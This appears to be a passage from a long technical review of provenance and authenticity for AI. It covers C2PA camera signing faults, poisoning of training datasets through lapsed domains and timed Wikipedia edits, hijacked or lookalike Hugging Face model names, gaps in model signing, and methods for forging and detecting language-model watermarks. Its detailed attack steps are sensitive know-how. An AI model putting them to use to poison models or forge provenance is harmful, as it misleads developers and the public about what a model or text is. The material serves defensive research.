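Defenders of C2PA can argue that these are failures of implementation and that the cryptography held. Horshack himself said in Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* that he had bypassed the cryptography without compromising it. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* suggests the fix is probably simple, since the camera could refuse to sign a multiple exposure that starts from an unauthenticated file. Even Golaszewski and colleagues call the underlying cryptography "battle tested".

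This defence is right about the cryptography. Nobody in these cases produced a signature without access to a signing key, whereas someone who forges a watermark can often imitate the secret pattern without the key. The makers can therefore fix the faults without inventing new mathematics.

But Nikon's mistake explains only why the camera signed the pug. Checking tools kept accepting such pictures because the standard lets them skip the revocation check. The replaceable timestamps and the optional AI field also come from the standard, so a company could follow it exactly and still have these problems. Certification doesn't make up for this because, according to Golaszewski and colleagues, the conformance programme certifies products without technical review.

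Implementation faults also matter more in a shared system, because a forger can choose the weakest camera. If each of 200 camera models had a 1% chance of such a fault (an illustrative figure), there would be an 87% chance that at least one had it. But the manifest can identify the camera model, so a newspaper can stop trusting a faulty model and still accept pictures from others.

Heise online proposes that camera makers jointly check new firmware for such faults before release. Golaszewski and colleagues call for independent audits and strict revocation checks, and they advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence. That advice is sound for a picture from a stranger. A picture editor who knows the photographer faces less risk, because they can ask for the original file and the other frames from the shoot, and use the signature as one check among several.

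## Can poisoned data or a tampered model pass a check of its source?

Poisoned data can pass a check of its source if the attacker has taken over a source the developer trusts. A tampered model can pass the same way, or if the check relies on a name that an attacker can register.

Data poisoning means putting examples into a model's training data so that the model learns something the attacker wants. The attacker may want the model to be inaccurate overall or to fail in one particular case, which takes very little data. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) trained an image model on about 400 million captioned pictures after replacing 1,000 of them, or one in 400,000. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of attempts. In a similar test, the attack got a chosen picture flagged as obscene over 90% of the time.

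### Filtering data by source

Nobody can inspect 400 million pictures, but a developer may know where each one came from. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, proposed a filter that uses this information. It groups the training data by source, such as the sensor that took a reading or the account that posted a message. It then trains one model on all the data *D* and another without the group $D_i$, and discards the group if

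$$A(D\setminus D_i)>A(D),$$

where *A* is the model's accuracy on a separate set of trusted examples. One poisoned reading hardly changes a model, but a hundred from the same sensor may change it enough to notice.

A developer without trusted examples can set aside half of each source's data for testing. To check a suspected source, the filter then has to exclude it from both the training and test data, or the source's own examples will be used to evaluate it. In a small simulation, dropping a compromised source from the training data alone lowered measured accuracy from 82% to 78%, because the test data still contained its false examples. Dropping it from both raised measured accuracy to 93%.

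Baracaldo and colleagues tested the version with trusted examples on simulated devices. In one test, two of 12 devices sent poisoned data, and the filter detected it almost perfectly once it had 280 trusted examples. The filter did less well in other tests. With 50 examples per device and a fifth of the devices compromised, it raised accuracy from 62% to 73%, but a model trained only on honest data reached 93%. With a tenth of the devices compromised, it lowered accuracy from 86% to 83%, probably because it discarded honest devices.

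The filter also has to train a new model for every source, which is easy for a dozen sensors and a small classifier. But the pictures in LAION-400M, the collection Carlini and colleagues used, come from 5.6 million web domains, so filtering them by domain would take millions of training runs.

### How poison escapes the filter

The filter assumes that nobody can forge the source labels and that the attacker controls only some of the sources. The tests made detection easier because each compromised device sent only poisoned data and the others sent none.

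Suppose ten sensors send 100 readings each, and 100 of the 1,000 readings are poisoned. If all the poison comes from one sensor, dropping that sensor leaves 900 clean readings. The model improves, and the filter correctly discards that sensor.

Now suppose each sensor sends 90 honest readings and 10 poisoned ones. Dropping any one sensor leaves 900 readings, 90 of them poisoned. The share of poison is still 10%, so the new model is about as bad as the old one and no sensor stands out. An attacker could arrange this by breaking into the computer that collects and labels the readings, or by tampering with software that every sensor runs.

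An attacker who can forge labels can also make the filter reject data from an honest source. If they send 100 poisoned readings labelled as coming from sensor 3, the filter may discard that sensor's 100 honest readings along with them. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance* (Stokes, England and Kane, 2021) proposes protecting training data with cryptographic authentication, which makes such labels harder to fake. But an attacker who controls the sensor can still send false readings under its genuine label.

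The filter can miss poison even when it all comes from one source. Baracaldo and colleagues designed it for an attacker who wants to lower the model's overall accuracy. Poison that makes a model misclassify one photograph may not affect its accuracy on anything else, so the comparison gives no reason to discard the source.

### Buying a trusted web address

An attacker can take over a web source without breaking into anything. If the owner stops paying for the domain name, anyone can register it.

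Because of copyright, privacy and storage costs, the makers of many large picture datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If an address changes hands after the list is published, the new owner can replace a picture of a dog with something else before a developer downloads it. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning. The source label is still accurate, because the picture does come from the listed address.

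They calculated that an attacker could have spent $60 on lapsed domains and controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures. Older datasets contain more lapsed domains, and $1,000 would have been enough to control at least 0.6% of one from 2014. Even a new dataset can contain them. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it came out, lapsed domains holding 0.1% of its pictures could be bought for under $1,000.

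The attacker can't change the captions, so they need domains that host pictures with captions suited to the attack. These weren't hard to find for the training experiment, where all 1,000 pictures had suitable captions and came from domains that would have cost $1,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues replaced the pictures only in their own copy of the dataset.

To find out whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months, but they returned only an error message. They also searched two datasets for signs that someone had already used the attack and found none. For LAION-400M, the search covered downloads up to August 2022, so it can't rule out later attacks.

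### What content hashes fix

A dataset's maker can prevent split-view poisoning by publishing a hash of each picture alongside its address. The download program hashes each picture it receives and discards it if the result doesn't match the published hash. A new owner of the domain can't produce a different picture with the same hash, so the check catches every swapped picture if the maker computed the hashes before the attack.

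Harmless changes to a picture also alter its hash. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues rechecked the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018. About 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, mostly because websites resize and recompress pictures. A strict check would therefore have discarded more than 60% of the pictures still online. A perceptual hash, which stays the same after small changes, would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a poisoned picture to match it.

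After Carlini and colleagues warned the makers, hashes were added to six datasets, including LAION-400M. The researchers also added an optional hash check to the most popular download program. Three large datasets published after the warning still had no hashes. Two much older face datasets had included hashes for years, but most of the programs people used to download them never checked the hashes.

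### Editing a page just before someone copies it

Hashes don't help if a page was already poisoned when it was copied. Wikipedia asks developers to train on its official copies instead of scraping the live site, and it made copies of the English edition twice a month. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but an edit present when a copy is made stays in that copy permanently. Everyone who downloads it gets a file that comes from Wikipedia and matches any hash Wikipedia publishes.

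The program copied the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict from the previous run when it would reach a given article, to within about half an hour. They combined these predictions with records of how long volunteers took to undo edits, and estimated that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they studied, the estimates ranged from about 1% to 25%.

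They made no edits, so these figures are calculations, not results of an attack. Wikipedia blocks suspicious editors, so changing 6.5% of the encyclopedia would be very hard. But an attacker who cares about one subject would need to change only a few articles.

Carlini and colleagues suggest copying articles in random order over a day, which would protect about 90% of them from a single badly timed edit. Wikipedia could also hold each copy back for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors make in the meantime. In past records, volunteers undid half of the bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day. The remaining edits tend to be hard to notice, and a careful poisoner would aim to write that kind.

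### Lookalike model names

Developers usually download an AI model by name from a repository, most often Hugging Face. A name there has two parts, the account and the model, as in openai/privacy-filter. An attacker can register an account with a similar name and copy the model's description. Protect AI's *Unveiling AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* describes attackers registering the names of well-known organisations on the site.

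In May 2026 somebody published a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter on Hugging Face, under the name Open-OSS/privacy-filter. The copy reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's documentation. Unlike the original, it told users to run a program, which on Windows installed software that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the fake became the site's top trending repository in under 18 hours, with about 244,000 downloads.

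The download count was almost certainly inflated, so it doesn't show how many people the attack harmed. Of the 667 accounts that had liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two automatic patterns. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. Popularity is a poor check of a model's source because an attacker can create it with fake accounts.

### Abandoned account names

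Reading a model's name carefully doesn't help if the attacker has the original name, though it might reveal that Open-OSS isn't OpenAI. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that anyone could re-register the name of an organisation that had deleted its Hugging Face account. A program that tried to download the old model would then get whatever the new owner had uploaded under that name.

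The danger is greater when the organisation has moved its models to another account first, for example after a merger. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so existing programs keep working and their developers have no reason to update them. If the organisation then deletes the old account and an attacker registers its name, the redirect stops and the programs download the attacker's model instead, possibly without the developers ever seeing an error message.

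Saraf and Balassiano, of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both services let customers run models from Hugging Face, and both still listed models whose makers had deleted their accounts. For each service, they registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing a hidden program. When they deployed each model, the program gave them remote access to the environment it ran in. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim.

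Google responded by scanning its catalogue daily for models with missing owners and blocking those models from deployment. Saraf and Balassiano also told Microsoft and Hugging Face about the risk, but describe no comparable fix by either company. In September 2025, Saraf and Balassiano warned that the risk remained.

Developers can protect themselves by pinning, which means requesting one exact version of a model by its identifier instead of the latest version. An attacker who takes over the model's name can't supply different files under that identifier. Developers can also keep their own copy of the model. Neither measure helps if the version they first chose was already malicious.

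### What a signature on a model establishes

A publisher can sign a model so that users don't have to rely on its name or address. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes the main standard for this. The signing program hashes every file in the release and signs the list of hashes, much as a C2PA camera does with its assertions.

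Developers can sign with an ordinary certificate or a bare key, but many find it hard to keep a key safe for years. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids this by issuing a short-lived key. The developer logs in through an identity provider, such as an email service, and Sigstore ties the key to that identity. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) explains that Sigstore also relies on a public log, which lets outsiders check what each identity has signed.

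As with a photograph, a valid signature shows only that whoever controlled the key or account signed these exact files. If a company unknowingly trains a model on poisoned pictures and signs the result, the signature is still valid. The company could sign its datasets too, as *Sentry* (2025) proposes, but *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that there is no efficient cryptographic way to prove which data a model was trained on.

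The signature also covers only the files the publisher included. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) attacks releases in which the publisher has signed the model's weights but not the templates that format its input. An attacker can change the templates, and therefore the model's behaviour, without invalidating the signature. The OMS standard allows publishers to sign the whole release, which would stop this attack, but publishers on open repositories rarely do so.

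*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) is about quantised copies of models, which store the weights less precisely. Quantising changes the files, so the original signature no longer matches. A user who downloads a quantised copy from a stranger has to trust the stranger, even if the model's publisher signed all the original files.

### The wrong signer

Anyone can sign a model, including an attacker. The people behind Open-OSS/privacy-filter could have signed their files with their own key, and the signature would have been valid. A user would have rejected the files only by checking whether the signature was OpenAI's.

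The OMS tool therefore requires the user to specify whose signature to expect. This works if the user already knows who should have signed the model, but if they copy the identity from the fake model's page, the attacker's signature will pass the check. NVIDIA tells its customers to download the certificate from NVIDIA's website before checking a model, which is safer, although the check then depends on having the right web address.

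Carlini and colleagues mention that attackers have bought expired domains to take over the email addresses that used them. If a publisher's signing identity is an email address at an expired domain, whoever buys the domain might be able to sign in as the publisher and produce a valid signature.

### A compromised signer

Signed build records also describe how a file was made. A record that follows the SLSA framework lists the system that built the software, the instructions it followed and the components it used. Someone who swaps the finished file can't produce a matching record, but someone who gets inside the build system can.

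SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) describes how, in May 2026, attackers compromised 42 software packages from TanStack, a maker of tools for web developers. They exploited a misconfigured build process and took a login token from the build machine's memory. They used the token to publish malicious packages through TanStack's own system and obtain valid signatures from Sigstore. The malware then spread to more than 170 packages, including some published under the name of the AI company Mistral.

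The SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks security incidents, called it the first documented attack of its kind on npm, the registry where TanStack publishes, to ship malware with valid SLSA Build Level 3 records. It also reported that the attackers never stole the maintainers' npm passwords. The SLSA project disputes that the build system met Level 3, because it didn't isolate builds from one another as that level requires.

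SLSA is probably right about the level, but this doesn't help someone who has only the record, since SLSA itself says the attackers' records were indistinguishable from real ones. A user who wants Level 3 protection has to check separately whether the build system meets the requirements. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) sensibly treats such records as strong evidence of how someone produced a file, but not as proof that the file is safe.

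### Who signs and who checks

NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue, and OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google's model-sharing site Kaggle has also integrated the standard. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that people still have to set up signature checks by hand for the models a server downloads, so a signed model may run without anyone verifying it.

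Hugging Face lets users sign the changes they upload, but *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) found no stated signing policy on the site, which then held more than 590,000 models. Voluntary signing has also spread slowly in ordinary software. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of nearly 400,000 sampled code changes on GitHub had a correct signature. By contrast, Maven Central, a registry for Java software, has required signatures since 2005.

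As long as unsigned models are common, a missing signature doesn't look suspicious, so an attacker can leave it out. If a publisher signs all its models, a company can prevent this by configuring its servers to refuse any unsigned model under that publisher's name.

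## Can forged watermarks be told from genuine ones?

A provider can often tell a forged text watermark from a genuine one, but usually needs at least a thousand tokens from the same source. The ordinary detector only counts green tokens, and a good forgery has enough of them to pass. The provider can instead look at where the green tokens fall, or use several secret keys and check whether a text matches more than one.

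### Gaps in the forger's knowledge

A forger who learns a watermark from samples knows little about word sequences that the samples don't contain. Suppose many samples include "the weather was mild", so the forger can tell that "mild" is green after "the weather was". If no sample includes "the otter was", the forger has to guess which words are green after it. The provider's program has the key, so it can favour green words equally well after either phrase.

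Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) built a test on this difference in *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks*. For example, a watermark might make a quarter of the vocabulary green, and half the word sequences in a forged text might also occur in the forger's samples. If the forger picks a green token 95% of the time in that half and 25% of the time, by chance, in the other half, the text is 60% green. The ordinary detector would give the same score to a genuine text that is 60% green, but the genuine text would have roughly the same share of green tokens in both halves.

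The provider doesn't have the forger's samples, so it has to estimate which sequences are familiar. Gloaguen and colleagues counted how often each sequence occurs in C4, a large public collection of web text. The estimate doesn't have to be precise, since even counts from a collection of mathematical texts worked reasonably well on news articles forged by watermark stealing.

### The statistic

The test measures the correlation between colour and familiarity and scales it by the square root of the text's length:

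$$Z=\sqrt{T}\,S,\qquad S=\frac{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)(y_t-\bar y)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (x_t-\bar x)^2\,\sum_t (y_t-\bar y)^2}}.$$

Here $x_t$ is 1 if token *t* is green and 0 if it is red, $y_t$ is the estimated familiarity of the sequence that ends with it, and *T* is the number of tokens. If colour and familiarity are unrelated, *Z* falls outside −2.58 to 2.58 only 1% of the time. A correlation of 0.1 gives a *Z* of 2 in a text of 400 tokens, which could easily be chance, and a *Z* of 4 in one of 1,600 tokens, which almost certainly isn't.

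Colour and familiarity are slightly related even in genuine text. The watermark rarely changes a word that is almost certain, such as "America" after "the United States of", and such sequences are usually familiar. Familiar sequences in genuine text therefore tend to be a little less green than others. The size of this effect varies between texts. When Gloaguen and colleagues corrected for it with a single average from other genuine texts, the test raised too many false alarms.

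Their main version, called Reprompting, corrects for it by generating a new text for comparison. The provider gives its own model the first 25 tokens of the suspect text and has it write a watermarked continuation. This produces a genuine text with the same opening, and probably on a similar subject. The test then computes

$$Z_R=\frac{S-S'}{\sqrt{1/T+1/T'}},$$

where *S* is the correlation in the rest of the suspect text, *S′* is the correlation in the new one, and *T* and *T′* are their lengths. Subtracting *S′* removes the effect of predictable phrases, so a large difference suggests that the writer didn't have the key.

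Another version takes less compute and doesn't need a new text. It measures familiarity by how common a single earlier token is, which depends much less on whether the next word was predictable. It worked only when the green list depended on the previous three tokens, and it caught fewer forgeries than Reprompting (55% of 1,000-token texts, compared with 85%).

### How many forgeries the test catches

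Gloaguen and colleagues watermarked Llama 2 7B and forged its watermark by watermark stealing with 30,000 samples and by training a small model on 640,000 samples. They tested only texts that had already passed the ordinary detector. The table shows the percentage of forgeries that Reprompting caught when they set the false positive rate to 1%. A false positive is a genuine text classified as forged.

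| Forging method | Tokens that determine the green list | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | 1 | 62 | 93 | 100 | 100 |
| Stealing | 2 | 16 | 37 | 73 | 91 |
| Stealing | 3 | 47 | 85 | 99 | 100 |
| Training on samples | 1 | 48 | 86 | 100 | 100 |
| Training on samples | 2 | 57 | 91 | 100 | 100 |

The measured false positive rate was 0–1%, so the test was about as reliable on genuine text as intended. The three-token watermark was also stronger than the others, so the table doesn't show the effect of context length alone.

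Detection improves with length about as much as the formula predicts. If the correlations in forged and genuine text differ by 0.18, $Z_R$ averages about 2.8 at 500 tokens and 4.0 at 1,000. The test should then catch about 61% and 93% of forgeries, which almost exactly matches the first row.

Most forgeries are much shorter than 1,000 tokens. The texts in this experiment had 50 to 400 tokens each, and Gloaguen and colleagues joined them to reach the lengths in the table. In a separate experiment with answers to everyday instructions, the test caught only 3–25% of forgeries at 200 tokens. It caught 45–59% at that length when Mistral 7B was the watermarked model.

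The test is therefore better at exposing an account that publishes many forgeries than at clearing a provider of blame for one offensive post. The provider also has to know that the texts come from the same source. If half of them are genuine, the average difference in correlation is about half as large, and the provider needs roughly four times as much text to reach the same score.

The test also worked on SelfHash, where it caught 70–83% of stolen watermarks at 1,000 tokens. On Aaronson's scheme, which has no green list, it caught 90% of forgeries at 500 tokens, although its false positive rate rose to about 2%. It did worse on a watermark that follows one long, fixed key sequence, catching 65% of forgeries in an easier setting and 30% in a harder one.

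Collecting more samples doesn't help the forger much. When Gloaguen and colleagues gave the forger nine times as much training data, the share of 1,000-token forgeries that the test detected fell only from 94% to 87%, at a false positive rate of one in a thousand. Language has too many rare sequences for a larger collection to cover them all. Using the same model as the provider didn't hide the forgery either, because the forger still lacked the key.

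### Forgeries the test can't catch

The test relies on gaps in the forger's knowledge, so it can't catch a forger who has the key. Gloaguen and colleagues also exclude Unigram, which uses a single green list, because no sequence is unfamiliar to a forger who has learned that list.

Piggyback edits should also pass the test, since nearly all of the text is genuine. Gloaguen and colleagues inserted human writing into genuine watermarked texts until it made up a fifth of the total, and separately had a program paraphrase genuine texts. Neither change raised the false positive rate. That protects people who edit a chatbot's answer honestly, but someone who reverses the meaning by changing a few words is also unlikely to be caught.

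The experiments used news articles and answers to everyday instructions. Harmful text could pose a different problem, because the provider's model may refuse to continue the opening of the suspect text if it is hate speech, and a refusal is a poor comparison.

Only the provider can run the test, because it requires the key, and the Reprompting version also requires the watermarked model. But a provider accused of publishing something harmful would benefit from a finding of forgery. An outsider would have more reason to believe that finding if an independent examiner ran the test under a confidentiality agreement.

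### Newer forging methods

No published study appears to have run this test on texts forged with DITTO, RLSpoofer or adaptive stealing, so it is unknown whether those methods evade it. Huang and colleagues cited the test but judged RLSpoofer's forgeries by whether the ordinary detector accepted them and by their meaning, fluency and general quality. None of those measures depends on where the green tokens fall.

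*DITTO* and adaptive stealing probably leave the same kind of trace. *DITTO* strengthens a watermark learned by training on samples, and the test can catch watermarks learned this way. Adaptive stealing computes all its scores from one fixed collection of samples, so the scores contain no information about sequences missing from that collection.

The test's result on RLSpoofer's forgeries is harder to predict. RLSpoofer's 100 training examples contain only about 50,000 watermarked tokens, so it can't have learned the colours of many particular sequences. Its training also favours positions where several words would fit, and a genuine watermark has the most effect at those positions too. Its forgeries may therefore be harder to tell from genuine watermarks, or the small sample may leave even larger gaps in what it learned and make them easier to detect.

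Gloaguen and colleagues suspect that a forger could avoid leaving the trace by learning the green lists adaptively, and they offer no proof that their test will catch future attacks. For example, a forger could query the provider's model about unfamiliar phrases as they come up, though this would require new queries for each text.

### Using several keys

Aremu and colleagues propose changing how the provider adds the watermark to make forgeries easier to detect. The provider keeps several secret keys and picks one at random for each answer. A forger who trains a model on these answers captures a mixture of several watermarks, so the forged text may match more than one key. A genuine answer should match only the key that the provider used for it.

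The detector tries every key. If none matches, it reports that the text isn't the provider's. If exactly one matches, it accepts the text as genuine, and if two or more match, it treats this as a sign of forgery. With four keys, the provider sets the false positive rate for each key to about 0.25%, which keeps the overall rate for unmarked text at 1%.

With a single key, a stronger forged watermark is more likely to pass. With several keys, it can be too strong. If a forgery matches each of *r* keys independently with probability *p*, the chance that it matches exactly one is

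$$r\,p\,(1-p)^{r-1}\ \le\ \left(1-\tfrac{1}{r}\right)^{r-1}.$$

With four keys, a strong forgery that matches each key 90% of the time passes only 0.4% of the time. A forger does best when each key matches 25% of the time, which gives a 42% chance of passing. But it is hard to aim for 25% without access to the detector.

This limit holds however many samples the forger collects, whereas most watermarks become easier to forge as samples accumulate. It is still a weak guarantee, because the maximum falls only to 39% with eight keys, and no number of keys brings it below about 37%. The limit also assumes that the keys match independently and that the forger can't sort the samples by key.

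### Results for text

The measured success rates were well below that maximum. Aremu and colleagues counted a forgery as successful only if the detector accepted it and the text was harmful. The table shows success rates in percent on two collections of harmful requests. The middle column shows the rates if the provider used four keys but accepted a text that matched any of them.

| Attack | Requests | One key | Four keys, any match accepted | Four keys, exactly one match required |
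|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing | AdvBench | 75 | 51 | 21 |
| Stealing | RealHarmfulQ | 73 | 45 | 18 |
| Training on samples | AdvBench | 82 | 54 | 6 |
| Training on samples | RealHarmfulQ | 74 | 48 | 1 |

Part of the benefit comes from dividing the forger's samples among four keys, which makes each watermark harder to learn. The rule against multiple matches accounts for the rest. With eight keys, stealing succeeded even less often, 12% of the time on AdvBench and 6% on RealHarmfulQ. Choosing at random among four kinds of watermark as well as among keys also reduced success, to 9% and 13%.

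The difference between the last two columns is the share of harmful forgeries that matched several keys, which was 30% for stealing on AdvBench. A text that matches several keys is evidence that someone tried to forge the watermark, whereas an ordinary detector gives a failed forgery the same result as unmarked text. If a forger published ten texts and each had a 30% chance of matching several keys, there would be a 97% chance that at least one did.

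Honest users can also produce text watermarked with more than one key by combining answers. If a student pastes together three answers from a provider with four keys, the answers will carry watermarks from at least two keys 94% of the time, although each watermark may be too diluted to detect. Aremu and colleagues therefore recommend that the detector report "multiple keys detected: requires review" instead of reporting a forgery.

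The defence has only small drawbacks for the provider. With four keys, the detector missed 3% of genuine texts, up from none with one key, because each key needs a higher threshold. Paraphrasing removed the watermark about as often as it did without the defence. Checking a text against several keys takes very little computation, but checking a picture takes more because the detector may first have to run the image model backwards.

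### Results for images

Aremu and colleagues also tried the defence on Tree-Ring, in a small study of forgeries made by averaging watermarked pictures. The attack succeeded every time when the watermark used one key, and 2% of the time when it used four. Averaging pictures made with four keys combines the keys' patterns, so the forgery matches several keys.

Averaging fewer pictures worked better. With five, the attacker succeeded 45% of the time against four keys. In such a small sample, at least three of the five pictures will share a key about 41% of the time, which may explain much of this success. However, these forgeries were visibly damaged, with a typical pixel error of about 13% of the brightness range. Those made from 50 or more pictures looked better, but the detector rejected them for matching several keys.

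The defence doesn't work against an attacker who needs only one watermarked picture. Imprinting copies the noise pattern of a single picture, which has a single key, so the forgery matches one key just as a genuine picture would. Aremu and colleagues successfully forged a watermark this way and acknowledge that their method doesn't protect against such attacks. Piggyback edits to text pass for the same reason.

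### Sorting the samples by key

An attacker who can sort the samples by key can train on one group and forge one watermark, which removes most of the protection. Aremu and colleagues first tested an attacker who already had some samples labelled by key. The attacker trained a classifier on them, used it to sort 10,000 new texts watermarked with SelfHash, and learned the watermark from the largest group.

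| Labelled samples per key | Texts sorted correctly | Successful forgeries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 38% | 6% |
| 500 | 77% | 59% |
| 5,000 | 92% | 65% |

A provider wouldn't normally reveal which key it had used, so this is close to a worst case. But attackers can also sort samples without labels by grouping texts that seem to share a watermark. With 5,000 samples per key, this succeeded up to 62% of the time against Unigram and 45% against SelfHash. Both rates exceed the 42% limit, which applies only to attackers who can't sort. Unigram texts are probably easier to sort because each key favours the same words in every text.

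SelfHash seemed to resist an attacker who didn't know how the watermark worked, with success rates of 0–1% at 5,000 samples per key. But when the attacker also didn't know the number of keys, the success rate was 35% with 1,000 samples per key and 0% with 5,000. An attacker with 5,000 samples per key could discard most of them, so the provider should plan for a 35% success rate. It should also plan for an attacker who knows the method, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle.

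The multi-key defence requires a new random choice of key for every answer, so the provider can't also use those keys to trace text to individual customers. If it gave each customer a separate key, anyone with an account could collect thousands of samples made with one key.

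## Can a watermark be made that cannot be forged?

A text watermark can be provably unforgeable, but only in a limited sense. The proof rules out an attacker producing text that passes the watermark check but differs greatly from everything the model wrote. It doesn't cover an attacker who inserts a "not" into a genuine answer. For pictures, the defence that has done best in tests ties the watermark to what the picture shows.

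### Unforgeability as a game

Cryptographers often define security as a game that an attacker tries to win. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, define unforgeability this way. The provider creates its keys, and the attacker sends the model as many prompts as they like and keeps the watermarked answers. The attacker can also use the detector as often as they like. They then submit a text ζ and win if the detector accepts it although it isn't close to any answer they received. The watermark is unforgeable if, for every attacker with realistic computing time,

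$$\Pr\bigl[\mathrm{Ver}(\zeta)=1\ \text{and}\ \Phi(\zeta,y)=0\ \text{for every answer } y\bigr]\le \mathrm{negl}(\lambda).$$

Here Ver is the detector's verdict, and Φ is 1 if ζ is close to *y* or to part of it. The security parameter λ roughly corresponds to the length of the key, and negl(λ) is a probability that shrinks extremely fast as λ grows.

This requirement is much stricter than a low false positive rate, which covers only writers who know nothing about the key. Lin and colleagues point out that even honest people may not meet that condition. Someone who reads a chatbot's answers and then writes their own essay has seen watermarked text, and their wording may reflect it.

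### Why small edits stay possible

Ordinary digital signatures use a stricter rule, which treats any message the key holder never signed as a forgery. Under that rule, a watermark detector would have to reject a genuine essay after a student corrected a comma, but if the watermark is meant to survive editing, the detector has to accept that essay. No detector can do both, so the definition of forgery has to permit changes up to some limit.

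The guarantee does not cover piggyback spoofing, wherever the limit on closeness is set. If two texts count as close when they differ in at most 5% of their words, an attacker can change up to ten words of a 200-word answer, and reversing a medical warning takes only one. A 1% limit still allows two changes, and it lets anyone remove the watermark by changing three words.

A limit based on meaning would be more useful, but Lin and colleagues doubt that any single yes-or-no rule can match people's judgements about who is responsible for a text. They add recoverability, which means that the detector also returns the original passage. A reader can then see, for example, that the model wrote "safe" and somebody changed it to "not safe". Feng and colleagues pair robust and fragile signals, which reveal only that somebody changed the text.

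### Why a secret-key detector can't be public

The detector for a red-green watermark contains the secret key, so if a provider published the detector, anyone could write text full of green words.

Keeping the detector private causes other problems. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two examples. A patient who wants to know whether an AI wrote their medical summary has to show the summary to the AI provider. And if someone takes a provider to court over an offensive text, the court has to ask that same provider whether the text carries its watermark.

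A public-key signature avoids these problems, because anyone can check it with the public key, which doesn't help them sign.

*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) calls a public watermark unforgeable if people who have the detector still find it hard to work out how the provider adds the mark. This is a weaker guarantee than security in the game above, because a forger may not need to know the method. They can change a word and keep the change if the detector's score rises.

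### Hiding a signature in the text

Fairoze and colleagues hide a public-key signature in a language model's answer. In one version, the model first writes 16 characters normally. The program then signs those characters and hides the signature in the text that follows. The signature is 328 bits long, or 360 with error correction.

To hide one bit, the model writes the next 16 characters and the program computes a one-bit hash of the text so far. If the hash doesn't match the bit, the model tries a different continuation. About half of all attempts succeed, so each bit takes two attempts on average. When only one continuation makes sense, such as "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus", the program can accept a wrong bit and rely on the error-correcting code to correct it.

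At 16 characters per bit, 328 bits take 5,248 characters. In the experiments, a signature took about 1,000 tokens with 16-character pieces and about 2,000 with 32-character pieces. Many chatbot answers would be too short to contain one. GPT-4 Turbo rated the quality of 250 completions for each setting and gave similar scores with and without the watermark.

An attacker can easily remove the mark, as Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge, because small edits destroy the signature. Each hash covers all the text since the signed characters, so one changed letter near the beginning changes about half of the later bits. The scheme guarantees detection only if an unedited stretch of about 2,000 to 4,000 tokens survives. That is twice the length of a signature, so it must contain one complete signature.

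Their theorem against forgery also rules out only accepted texts that share no 16-character stretch with a genuine answer, and "the president of" is 16 characters long. The signature covers only that stretch, and everything needed to read the hidden bits is public. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out an attacker who copies a signed stretch and has another model write new text that hides the same signature. Fairoze and colleagues note that they can adapt the scheme to require a longer overlap. The attacker would then have to copy more, but the text that carries the signature would still be unsigned.

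### Signatures that survive edits

Lin and colleagues also sign the text that carries the signature. Their scheme divides an answer into blocks, and each block carries a signature of the block before it, so only the last block is unsigned.

An ordinary signature would fail if anyone changed a single bit of a signed block. The scheme therefore signs a property-preserving hash of the block, a short code that can be used to test whether another text is close to the original. The detector reads the code and its signature from the next block. It checks the signature, then uses the code to check that the block it received is close to the one the provider signed.

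Changing the code invalidates the signature, so a forger has to keep the code and find a very different text that the hash still registers as close to the original. A secure hash makes that infeasible. The detector can also use the code to reconstruct the original block (recoverability).

"Close" here means that few positions differ. Replacing a word is fine, but deleting one shifts everything after it, so the blocks around the deletion no longer match. An untouched stretch elsewhere in a long text can still pass. The version with a secret detector tolerates changes to a fixed share of each block, while in the public version that share shrinks as the blocks get longer.

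The paper is purely theoretical, so it gives no figures for text length or speed. The blocks would probably have to be long, because each must carry a signature and a code whose length grows with the block. *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (Milis, Sander and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no cryptographic text watermark is yet robust, fast and publicly checkable at once.

### Pseudorandom codes

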